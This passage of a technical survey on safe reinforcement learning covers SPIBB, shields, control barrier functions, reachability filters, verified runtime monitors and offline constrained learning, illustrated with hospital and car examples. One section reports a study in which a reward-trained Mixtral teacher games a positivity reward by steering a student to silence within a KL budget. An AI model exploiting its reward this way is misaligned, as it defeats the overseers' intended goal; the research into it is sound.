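| Low | 60 | 0.6 | 70 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.3 | 74 | 0.9 |
| High | 2 | 0.1 | 95 | 0.1 |

Ordinary Q-learning would give everyone the high dose because two patients did well on it. SPIBB keeps the probability of that dose at 0.1 and moves the other 0.9 to the medium dose. The policy's estimated value rises from 73.7 to 76.1, entirely because 60% of patients move from a dose with an estimated value of 70 to one with an estimated value of 74. Both policies give the high dose equally often, so its unreliable estimate of 95 doesn't affect the difference between them. The algorithm then recalculates the Q-values for the new policy, using a model estimated from the records, and repeats the step until nothing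 changes.

The example also shows how little evidence a threshold of 5 requires. If the Q-values are survival percentages, a 4-point difference between groups of 60 and 30 patients could easily be chance, and SPIBB would act on it even if each group had only five patients. The theorem takes this into account through the margin:

$$\zeta=4HV_{\max}\sqrt{2L/N_\wedge}\;-\;G,\qquad L=|\mathcal S|\ln 2+\ln\big(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta\big)$$

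Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $G$ is the estimated model's predicted gain over the baseline. A higher threshold shrinks the first term, and a larger predicted gain reduces the margin.

With realistic numbers, the margin is too wide to be useful. In one test, Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum score of 1. With a threshold of 20 and 90% confidence, the first term is about 126, so the theorem allows a loss over 100 times the best possible score. For 100 states and a margin of 0.1, the formula requires about 100 million records of each action in each state. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) tightened the proof but still needed over 10 million. They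 call this infeasible and treat the threshold as a setting to tune. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the requirement further by using known structure in the system.

The case for SPIBB at thresholds of 5 to 20 therefore rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid and examined the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This sometimes happened even with a large dataset, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. SPIBB's worst policies did at least as well as the baseline, except for slight losses when both the threshold and the dataset were very small. On random problems where the baseline was already good, every competing method failed this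 worst-case check.

A variant also lets the policy reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action, but not raise it. If both patients on the high dose had died, the variant would stop giving that dose. The theorem doesn't cover this variant, but it was safer in most of the tests. Laroche and colleagues suggest this is because a baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the ones it rarely takes are often bad. The original version did slightly better when random actions generated the data.

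Counting is harder when a state contains dozens of measurements and never repeats exactly. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted similar states as partial matches and used a neural network for the Q-values. With a threshold of at least 8, even the average of the worst 10% of policies beat the baseline, while ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the baseline. In a hospital, somebody would have to decide which patients are similar, and a poor choice would make rare cases look well recorded. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks, but its method learns by interacting with the environment.

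### What "safe" leaves out

Both methods protect the average result. Suppose a new policy saves 30 more of 900 ordinary patients and kills 20 more of 100 patients with kidney disease. It saves ten more lives overall, so both methods would accept it. A Seldonian constraint on deaths among kidney patients would block it, but only if someone thought of that group beforehand and had enough records of it. The constraint would still apply only to the group's average.

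The comparison also assumes that the baseline is acceptable. If doctors occasionally give a lethal dose, SPIBB may copy that habit exactly. Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe, and they add a shield that limits which actions the policy can choose.

Neither method detects confounding. In the earlier example of 200 patients, each dose has 100 records, so SPIBB would switch everyone to the harmful high dose. An acceptance test would estimate that the switch lowers mortality from 35% under the doctors to 28%, when mortality would actually rise to 40%. The guarantees also assume that future patients resemble past ones, and a new drug or a change in admissions can suddenly make that assumption false.

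### Staying close to an imitator

A looser form of protection is to let the new policy change freely as long as it stays near a model of what trusted people do. Several offline methods work roughly this way, and so does a common method of training language models with rewards. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

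If $\beta$ gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. If $\beta$ never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on divergence from the doctors' true policy would therefore rule out every action the doctors never take.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can fail when $\beta$ is a learned imitation. Suppose doctors never give a certain dose in some state, and the imitator gives it 1% of the time. By the measure used in training, the imitator is only 0.01 nats from the doctors. A policy that also gives the dose 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the doctors. A policy that always gives the dose has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

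Their main theorem shows that more training data does not fix this for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and favours short ones. Any program that fits the records can be altered by adding a rule that, after some event that has never happened before, the person starts maximising the reward by any means. The original and altered programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can separate them. If the added rule takes 20 bits to write, the imitator still gives the altered program about a millionth of the weight of the original. When the event happens, a reward-seeking policy can adopt the altered behaviour with a divergence from the imitator of roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats. Continuing that behaviour then adds almost no further divergence.

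That cost doesn't depend on how careful the demonstrators were. More data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the theorem shows that this increase is extremely slow. The argument matters most when the reward is so flawed that scoring near the maximum is dangerous, which is the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy trained with rewards played a teacher, and the original model played the student. The teacher scored points when the student's replies sounded positive, but it could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance early in the conversation to switch to silence. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply scored a neutral half point.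 With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher switched to silence part of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons.

This is evidence that a reward-trained policy can exploit the probability an imitator assigns to simple, unlikely behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is far from the idealised imitator, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment also had only six usable training runs, all on one artificial task.

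*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes a remedy, an imitator that asks for help. The imitator keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns.

| Explanation | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
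| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, and it asks a doctor the other 20% of the time. If the true explanation is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the doctors do. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the doctors. The imitator asks for help less often over time.

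Nobody could run the exact method, because it has to consider every program. Cohen and colleagues call finding a practical approximation an open question. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability might help, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks may miss the same explanation. The method also needs someone available to answer, which is easier to arrange on a hospital ward than in a moving car.

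SPIBB is less exposed to this problem, even when it has to use an imitator because nobody knows the doctors' exact probabilities. If the imitator wrongly gives an unrecorded dose 1% of the time, SPIBB also gives it 1% of the time, whereas a policy with an allowance of 5 nats could give it to every patient. The hospital can eliminate that 1% by removing doses with no comparable records from the imitator's options before training.

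## Blocking unsafe actions at run time with verified constraints

Safe policy improvement protects the average result. To rule out a specific kind of accident, engineers add a run-time constraint, a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect. The guarantee is the same whether the policy imitates demonstrations, comes from an offline algorithm or picks actions at random.

The guarantee depends on a *safety model*, a description of how the system can behave. Engineers use the model to compute a set of states, each with at least one action that is certain to keep the system in the set. If the system starts in the set and the component allows only such actions, the system never leaves. This holds even if the policy is bad, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy.

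The component that blocks unsafe actions is called a *shield* when states and actions are discrete. In continuous control it is called a *safety filter*, and it changes the proposed action as little as possible.

### Finding the doomed states

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds to limit wear. Part of the rule is

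$$\mathbf G(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf G(\text{level}<100)\ \wedge\ \mathbf G\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf X\,\text{close})\rightarrow\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\big)$$

where $\mathbf G$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf X$ means "at the next step". The last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A matching part covers opening.

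The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whatever the rule depends on (here, how recently the valve moved) and enters an error state if the rule is broken.
2. Combine the automaton with the safety model, so that each state records both the water level and the recent history of the valve.
3. Mark the error states as doomed.
4. Add every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a doomed state. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
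5. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

If $U$ is the set of error states and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that might follow action $a$ in state $s$, steps 3 and 4 are

$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{s:\ \text{for every } a,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\text{ contains a state in }D_k\}$$

For the tank, the combined model has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres.

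A small grid shows how the doomed set grows. A robot has to move from the start to the goal one cell at a time. On dry floor it goes where the policy sends it, but on ice any command may fail and send it one cell to the right instead.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row B** | dry | dry | dry | dry | goal |
| **Row A** | start | dry | ice | ice | pit |

The algorithm first marks the pit, A5, as doomed. It then marks A4, because every command there may end in a slide into the pit, and A3, because every command there may end in a slide to A4. It does not mark A2, because the robot can still go up or left from there. The search then stops.

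A robot on A3 has had no accident and is still two cells from the pit, but no policy can guarantee that it will stay out. The shield therefore blocks the move right from A2 and the moves down from B3, B4 and B5. A simpler check that blocked only moves directly into the pit would let the robot walk onto the ice, where blocking moves could no longer guarantee its safety.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, explains that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the combined model. The model grows quickly with the number of measurements, and ten measurements with ten levels each make ten billion states. Designers can shrink it by leaving out anything that does not affect safety, such as the position of the goal. The review reports shields for environments with billions of states, but adds that real applications may need far more.

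### Removing an action or replacing it

A shield can act before the policy chooses, by removing unsafe actions from its list of options, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice.

Suppose the robot is on A2 and its policy moves right with probability 70%, up with 20% and left with 10%. If the shield removes "right" before the policy chooses, the other two probabilities scale up to 67% and 33%. If it instead replaces "right" with a fixed substitute, say "left", the robot goes left 80% of the time and makes little progress. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy supply a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, in this case "up".

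Removal needs a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value can do this easily by choosing among the actions that remain. Replacement also works with a finished policy that has no connection to the shield, so a hospital or factory could add a shield to software it bought. With either method, the system may reach states that were rare in the policy's training data, which is one reason to consider training with the shield on.

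*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares removal, replacement and *projection*, which substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. All the methods kept the system safe in two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. Replacement, the simplest method, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. The methods were active during training, so the ranking may differ for a policy trained from records alone.

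Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more actions than it has to. For every blocked action, some environment that fits the model could then break the rule, whatever the controller did next. But a vague model fits many environments, so a shield built from one blocks many actions.

### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute shield treats an unlikely event like a likely one. If a sensor can fail at any moment and a failure can cause a crash, every state is doomed and no shield exists. A *probabilistic shield* uses the probabilities instead. Let $p_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps. It equals 1 in unsafe states, $p_0$ is 0 everywhere else, and otherwise

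$$p_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,p_{h-1}(s')$$

The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the robot slips on 10% of its moves on ice. On A4, the best command is "up", which has a 10% risk of dropping the robot into the pit. On A3, the best command is also "up", and the robot falls only if it slips twice, a risk of 1%. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the shield lets the robot step onto A3 but not onto A4. If the robot slips from A3 to A4 anyway, no action meets the threshold, and the shield needs a fallback such as the least risky action.

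As with any per-step limit, the small risks add up. A robot that crosses A3 fifty times has about a 40% chance of falling into the pit at least once. The review article discusses shields that also track earlier risks. Such shields are hard to compute, and they tend to be too cautious because they still count earlier risks that caused no harm.

Accepting a little risk can improve results a lot. In the review's simulation of a delivery drone, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield with a risk threshold of zero made the drone fly around a building. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it pass between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

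### Barrier functions for continuous control

A car has no list of states to search. Engineers instead look for a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive when the system is safe with room to spare, zero at the limit and negative outside it. Suppose the system follows

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$$

where $u$ is the control and the dot means rate of change. To keep $h$ from becoming negative, it is enough that $h$ never decreases when it is zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this condition to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. Used alone, it would let a controller do nothing until the last instant. The modern condition applies everywhere in the safe set:

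$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The rate parameter $\alpha$ is a positive number (the general theory allows any suitable increasing function of $h$). If the condition always holds, then $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a positive margin can shrink but never reach zero. A function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, some available control satisfies the condition.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If the policy proposes $u_\pi$, the filter applies

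$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

The constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on $u$, the solution has an explicit formula.

Take a car that is $d$ metres from a wall, travelling towards it at speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it by $b$. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, so a natural choice is

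$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, and the speed changes at rate $u$, which is negative for braking. Therefore

$$\dot h=-v-\frac{v}{b}u\ \ge\ -\alpha h\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad u\ \le\ b\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\Big)$$

Suppose a car is $d=50$ m from a wall, travelling at $v=20$ m/s, and can brake at up to $b=8$ m/s². Its stopping distance is 25 m, which leaves a margin of $h=25$ m. With $\alpha=0.5$, the acceleration limit is $8(0.625-1)=-3$ m/s², so the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. With $\alpha=1$, the limit is $8(1.25-1)=2$ m/s², so the car may still accelerate. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter with $\alpha=0.5$ changes this to braking at 3 m/s², while the filter with $\alpha=1$ allows it. Both filters prevent the car from hitting the wall if the model is correct, but a higher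 $\alpha$ lets the policy wait longer before braking.

When $h$ reaches zero, the limit is exactly $-8$, which the brakes can deliver. Other functions can require more braking than the car has. A common driving rule is to keep at least 1.8 seconds behind whatever is ahead, which suggests $h=d-1.8v$. At 20 m/s and 36 m from the wall, that $h$ is zero, and the condition requires braking at 11.1 m/s². The car could still stop in time, but its brakes can't meet the condition. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes a similar problem in simulated cruise control, where a filter built on the 1.8-second rule exceeded the comfort limit of a quarter of gravity when the car caught up with a slower one. A second barrier that allowed for limited braking met both the 1.8-second rule and the comfort limit by starting to brake earlier.

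Ames and colleagues give a general method for building a barrier when control is limited. The designer chooses an emergency manoeuvre and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the system started the manoeuvre now. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the distance to the wall, so $h(x)$ is again $d-v^2/(2b)$. For more complicated systems there may be no formula, and a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how the result changes with each part of the state. This takes a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions.

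Barrier filters can also fail because two constraints leave no permitted action, for instance when one requires braking for a pedestrian and another forbids braking in front of a lorry. The filter can also leave a robot stuck, a problem studied in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar. The policy proposes going straight ahead, the smallest safe change is to cancel the forward motion, and the robot stops safely in front of the pillar but never reaches its goal. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still list infeasible constraints and deadlock as open problems, and name high-dimensional or partly observable systems as the main obstacle to wider use.

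### Looking further ahead

A barrier condition checks only the current instant, and relies on $h$ to account for the future. Other methods compute the future explicitly.

*Reachability analysis* uses the set of all states the system could reach under any disturbance the model allows. Krasowski and colleagues describe one way to check a proposed action with it. The check assumes that the system takes the action for one step and then follows an emergency plan. The action passes if every reachable state is safe and the plan ends in a set where the system can stay safe.

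Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at between 6 and 8 m/s², and the controller decides every half second. The car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s when the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². After half a second, the car would have travelled 10.25 m and reached 21 m/s, and it would then need between 27.6 and 36.75 m to stop. The worst-case total is 47 m, less than the 50 m available, so the check passes. At the next decision, the wall is 39.75 m away. Holding the speed for another half second would leave 29.25 m, less than the 36.75 m the car might need to stop, so the check fails and the car brakes.

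For complicated systems, the computer replaces the exact set with a simpler, larger one. The check may then reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from accidents, like the search for doomed cells, to find the states from which the worst disturbance could force one. It usually does this by calculating a value at every point of a grid. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six. Once the values have been calculated, the controller only has to look up the one for its current state.

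A *predictive safety filter* plans a short trajectory at each step. It looks for controls $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that minimise

$$\|u_0-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in\mathcal X,\quad x_N\in\mathcal X_{\text{end}}$$

where $F$ is the model over one time step, $\mathcal X$ is the set of permitted states and $\mathcal X_{\text{end}}$ is a set in which a simple controller can keep the system safe for ever. The filter applies $u_0$ and plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it carries out the rest of the old one, which was already safe. Engineers don't need a barrier for the whole state space, only a small final set such as "the car is standing still". Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, say that planning several steps ahead addresses the short-sightedness of one-step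 conditions, at the price of a harder optimisation and stronger assumptions about the model. With 20 steps and four controls, the filter has to choose 80 numbers each time, compared with four for a barrier filter.

The *Simplex* architecture, which is simpler still, has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple *backup controller* with a proof, and a switch between them. The switch hands over to the backup controller just before the system would leave the region from which the backup can keep it safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding* (Bastani et al., 2019) uses a backup controller this way to override a learned policy, for systems with known dynamics. Krasowski and colleagues consider a failsafe controller the only feasible kind of replacement when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions. The disadvantage is that the backup takes over even when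 a slight correction would have been enough.

| Method | Work before use | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | Search all states of the model | Look up the allowed actions |
| Barrier filter | Find a valid $h$ | Solve a small quadratic program |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Fill a grid that grows exponentially with dimension | Look up a value |
| Predictive filter | Find a safe final set | Optimise a whole trajectory |
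| Simplex | Verify the backup and its safe region | Check whether the backup can still cope |

### What the proof assumes

For each of these methods, the theorem guarantees that the rule is never broken if the system behaves as the model says. The proof assumes this behavior, so somebody has to establish it by measurement.

Suppose $\alpha$ is so high that the filter intervenes only when $h$ reaches zero, which happens 25 m from the wall for a car travelling at 20 m/s. If every assumption is correct, the car stops just at the wall.

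| Assumption | Reality | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 8 m/s² | They deliver 6 | 10 m/s |
| Braking starts at once | It starts 0.2 seconds late | 8 m/s |
| The distance reading is correct | It is 2 m too long | 5.7 m/s |

The first result follows from $v^2=20^2-2\times6\times25=100$, which gives an impact speed of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. An impact at that speed can injure the passengers even though the mathematics is correct. The timing assumption also appears in published research. The barriers in the 2016 cruise control work assume no reaction delay.

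A lower rate parameter provides some protection by accident. With $\alpha=0.5$ and the same starting point as before, the filter would never command braking above about 4.9 m/s² on the way to the wall, so brakes limited to 6 m/s² would be sufficient. But this margin depends on the starting point, and a pedestrian who steps out 26 m ahead would remove it. The reliable solution is to define $h$ using the weakest braking the car might have. With $b=6$ and $\alpha=1$, the car at 50 m must brake at 1 m/s² instead of being allowed to accelerate at 2 m/s². Every such allowance makes the system slower or more hesitant when nothing is wrong.

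*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the dynamics differ from the model. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, the barrier condition drives it back. This works only if the system can apply the control that the condition requires. Once $h$ is negative, the car would have to brake harder than $b$ to satisfy its condition, which is impossible under the model.

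The rule can also be wrong. A car following a rule never to hit anything in front of it may brake so suddenly that another car hits it from behind. Designers often weaken the rule on purpose, since no car can prevent every collision that others might cause. Under what Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety, an unavoidable accident caused by somebody else does not count as a violation. The review article also notes that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

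In the hospital, rules about the action are easier to verify than rules about the patient. A pump's software can guarantee that the dose never exceeds 10 units an hour and never changes by more than 2 units at a time. The proof needs no model of the patient, because the rule restricts only the dose. A guarantee that blood pressure never falls below 50 would need a model that covers every possible patient's response, and nobody has one. The dose limit is still useful, but it doesn't protect a patient from getting too little of the drug, and it will occasionally block a dose that the patient needs. Constraints estimated from data can cover more than the dose, but with weaker guarantees.

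### Checking the model while the system runs

Since the guarantee depends on the model, a system should at least detect when the model is wrong. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does not help with this, because if the environment does something the model rules out, the algorithm treats the game as won and stops protecting the system.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add a check of the model itself. They describe the system as a program that alternates between a control decision and a stretch of physical motion given by differential equations. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X then checks a proof of the statement

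$$\text{init}\ \rightarrow\ [\{\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}\}^*]\ \text{safe}$$

which means that if the system starts in an acceptable state, it is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. A tool called ModelPlex turns the proven model into two tests in ordinary arithmetic. The *controller monitor* checks whether the proposed action is among those the proof covers. The *model monitor* compares the last change of state with the differential equations. For example, if the car brakes at a supposed 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second, its speed should fall from 20 to 19.2 m/s. If it falls only to 19.4, the brakes are delivering 6 and the proof no longer applies.

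*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a safety model for self-driving cars, explains that doing so moves the hard computation to the design stage, unlike reachability analysis during operation. While driving, the computer only has to plug measurements into a formula. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the most obvious way to use the monitors is to leave training alone and check every action of the finished policy. An action that fails the check needs a replacement, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) points out that tools like ModelPlex require the user to specify a fallback policy for each case.

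Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated car following another, using policies trained by trial and error. They ran the trained policies from each of 12,848 starting positions.

| Training steps | Policy | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Monitored | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | Monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
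| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored policy never crashed, as the theorem guaranteed. But from over 96% of starting positions, it braked too much and fell too far behind the car in front. The monitor allowed this because the proof covered only safety, not how well the policy followed the other car.

In a second experiment, the simulator sometimes moved the cars 2 units closer together, which the model did not allow for. With a 5% chance of this, the monitored policies, which had not crashed before, crashed from between 3 and 7 starting positions. In a further test, the number of starting positions that led to a crash rose from 3 at a 5% chance to 41 at 50%. These are all small shares of the starting positions.

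The method's response to a mismatch is unsuitable for a hospital. Once the model monitor fails, the learner may choose any action, on the grounds that the proof no longer distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. A variant that tries to return to states where the model is accurate reduced crashes at the 50% level from 41 to 34. Where exploration is forbidden, it is sensible to switch to a cautious backup controller and sound an alarm.

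A model monitor also detects an error only after the error has had an effect. While the car brakes gently, its motion is consistent with a maximum deceleration of either 6 or 8 m/s², so the monitor finds no mismatch. The difference appears only when the car first brakes fully, which may be 25 m from a wall, too late to avoid the impact.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own proof, and allow only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the system drops that model. With candidate braking rates of 6 and 8 m/s² and $\alpha=1$, the car at 50 m has to brake at 1 m/s² in case it has the weaker brakes. If an earlier test on an empty road has ruled those out, it may accelerate at 2 m/s². The guarantee now needs only one of the candidates to be correct, but the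 system must be more cautious until the data have eliminated the others. One version of the algorithm explores by deliberately picking actions that will distinguish the models, though every action it tries is safe if the true model is among the remaining candidates.

### Proving something about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that the policy never proposes an unsafe action. If the policy is a neural network, the proof has to cover infinitely many inputs.

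Most of the work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a tiny network with two of them:

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 for $x$ between 0 and 3. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so this method shows only that $y$ lies between −2 and 3, which is too loose. Splitting the problem at $x=1$ gives a proof. Below that point the second unit is off and $y=x$, which is at most 1. Above it both units are on and $y=x-(x-1)=1$.

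A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear problems and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. They used it on 300-unit networks from a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to prove, for example, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took many hours. They also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

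Newer tools combine quick bounds with selective splitting, and can check some properties of networks with millions of parameters. These are mostly local properties, such as whether any tiny change to one particular image can alter the network's output. Many control policies are small enough for stronger properties to be proved. Proving what the car will do, and not just what the network will output, requires following a whole set of possible states repeatedly through the network and a model of the car, and the approximations get looser with every round. The result depends on the same assumptions about brakes, sensors and timing as a filter does.

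Fulton and Platzer (2018) consider this kind of analysis appropriate when the learning phase is not safety-critical, which is the case for a policy trained entirely from records. But the proof applies only to one exact set of weights, so the hospital needs a new proof if it retrains the network on another year of data. A filter outside the network needs a new proof only when the equipment, the model or the rule changes.

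## Constraints when no trusted model exists

A hospital without a patient model good enough for a proof can still use its records to estimate which treatments lead to danger. The guarantees of the resulting constraints differ a lot between methods.

### A cost limit on fixed data

The simplest approach applies the constrained Markov decision process to the records, with a cost in every row, for instance 1 for each hour of dangerously low pressure. The usual tool is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\lambda$ on cost:

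$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\big)$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost, and $\kappa$ is the limit on cost. The learner improves the policy using the current penalty per unit of cost, then raises the penalty if the policy's cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under.

Suppose an aggressive treatment earns 10 points and causes 2 hours of danger, a cautious one earns 6 points and causes none, and the limit is an average of half an hour per patient. With a penalty of 1.9 points per hour of danger, the aggressive treatment scores 6.2 and beats the cautious one, but with a penalty of 2.1 it scores only 5.8. The policy therefore switches treatments whenever the penalty crosses 2. The best solution gives the aggressive treatment to a quarter of the patients and the cautious one to the rest.

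On a live system, the measured danger at least moves the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) in the right direction. With fixed data, the learner has to estimate the danger of a policy that nobody has used. If it estimates that the aggressive treatment causes only 0.4 hours of danger, the penalty weight falls to zero and everyone gets that treatment. If it estimates 0.6 hours for the cautious treatment, every policy seems to break the limit, so the penalty weight keeps rising until reward hardly counts. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lagrangian methods fail in these ways, either oscillating or producing policies that earn almost no reward.

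O3SRL replaces the continuous penalty weight with a short list of fixed weights. A bandit algorithm, which learns by repeated trials which option works best, picks a weight, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains with it for a few steps. Two weights were enough for strong results, and more than five added little. This method makes training steadier, but the limit still applies only to the average.

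### Learning which states can be kept safe

A shield avoids this problem by working out which states are doomed. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues introduced FISOR, which estimates the doomed states from records. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use the same construction. Each recorded state gets a score $h$ of −1 if it is safe and 25 if it is unsafe. A network then learns the worst score that lies ahead if the policy acts as safely as possible:

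$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

$V_h$ approximates the lowest $Q_h$ among the recorded actions, adapting the expectile method of implicit Q-learning to estimate a minimum instead of a maximum. The network therefore never has to evaluate a dose that nobody gave. If $V_h(s)$ is zero or less, the state is called *feasible* and the policy maximises reward. In other states, it minimises future constraint violation. In both cases the policy stays near the recorded actions, and no weight is needed to balance reward against violation.

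The discount factor limits how far ahead this method can detect an unavoidable accident. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state $k$ steps before the accident gets the value $26\times0.99^k-1$, which is negative when $k$ exceeds about 324, so the state counts as feasible. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, 324 steps take about 6.5 seconds.

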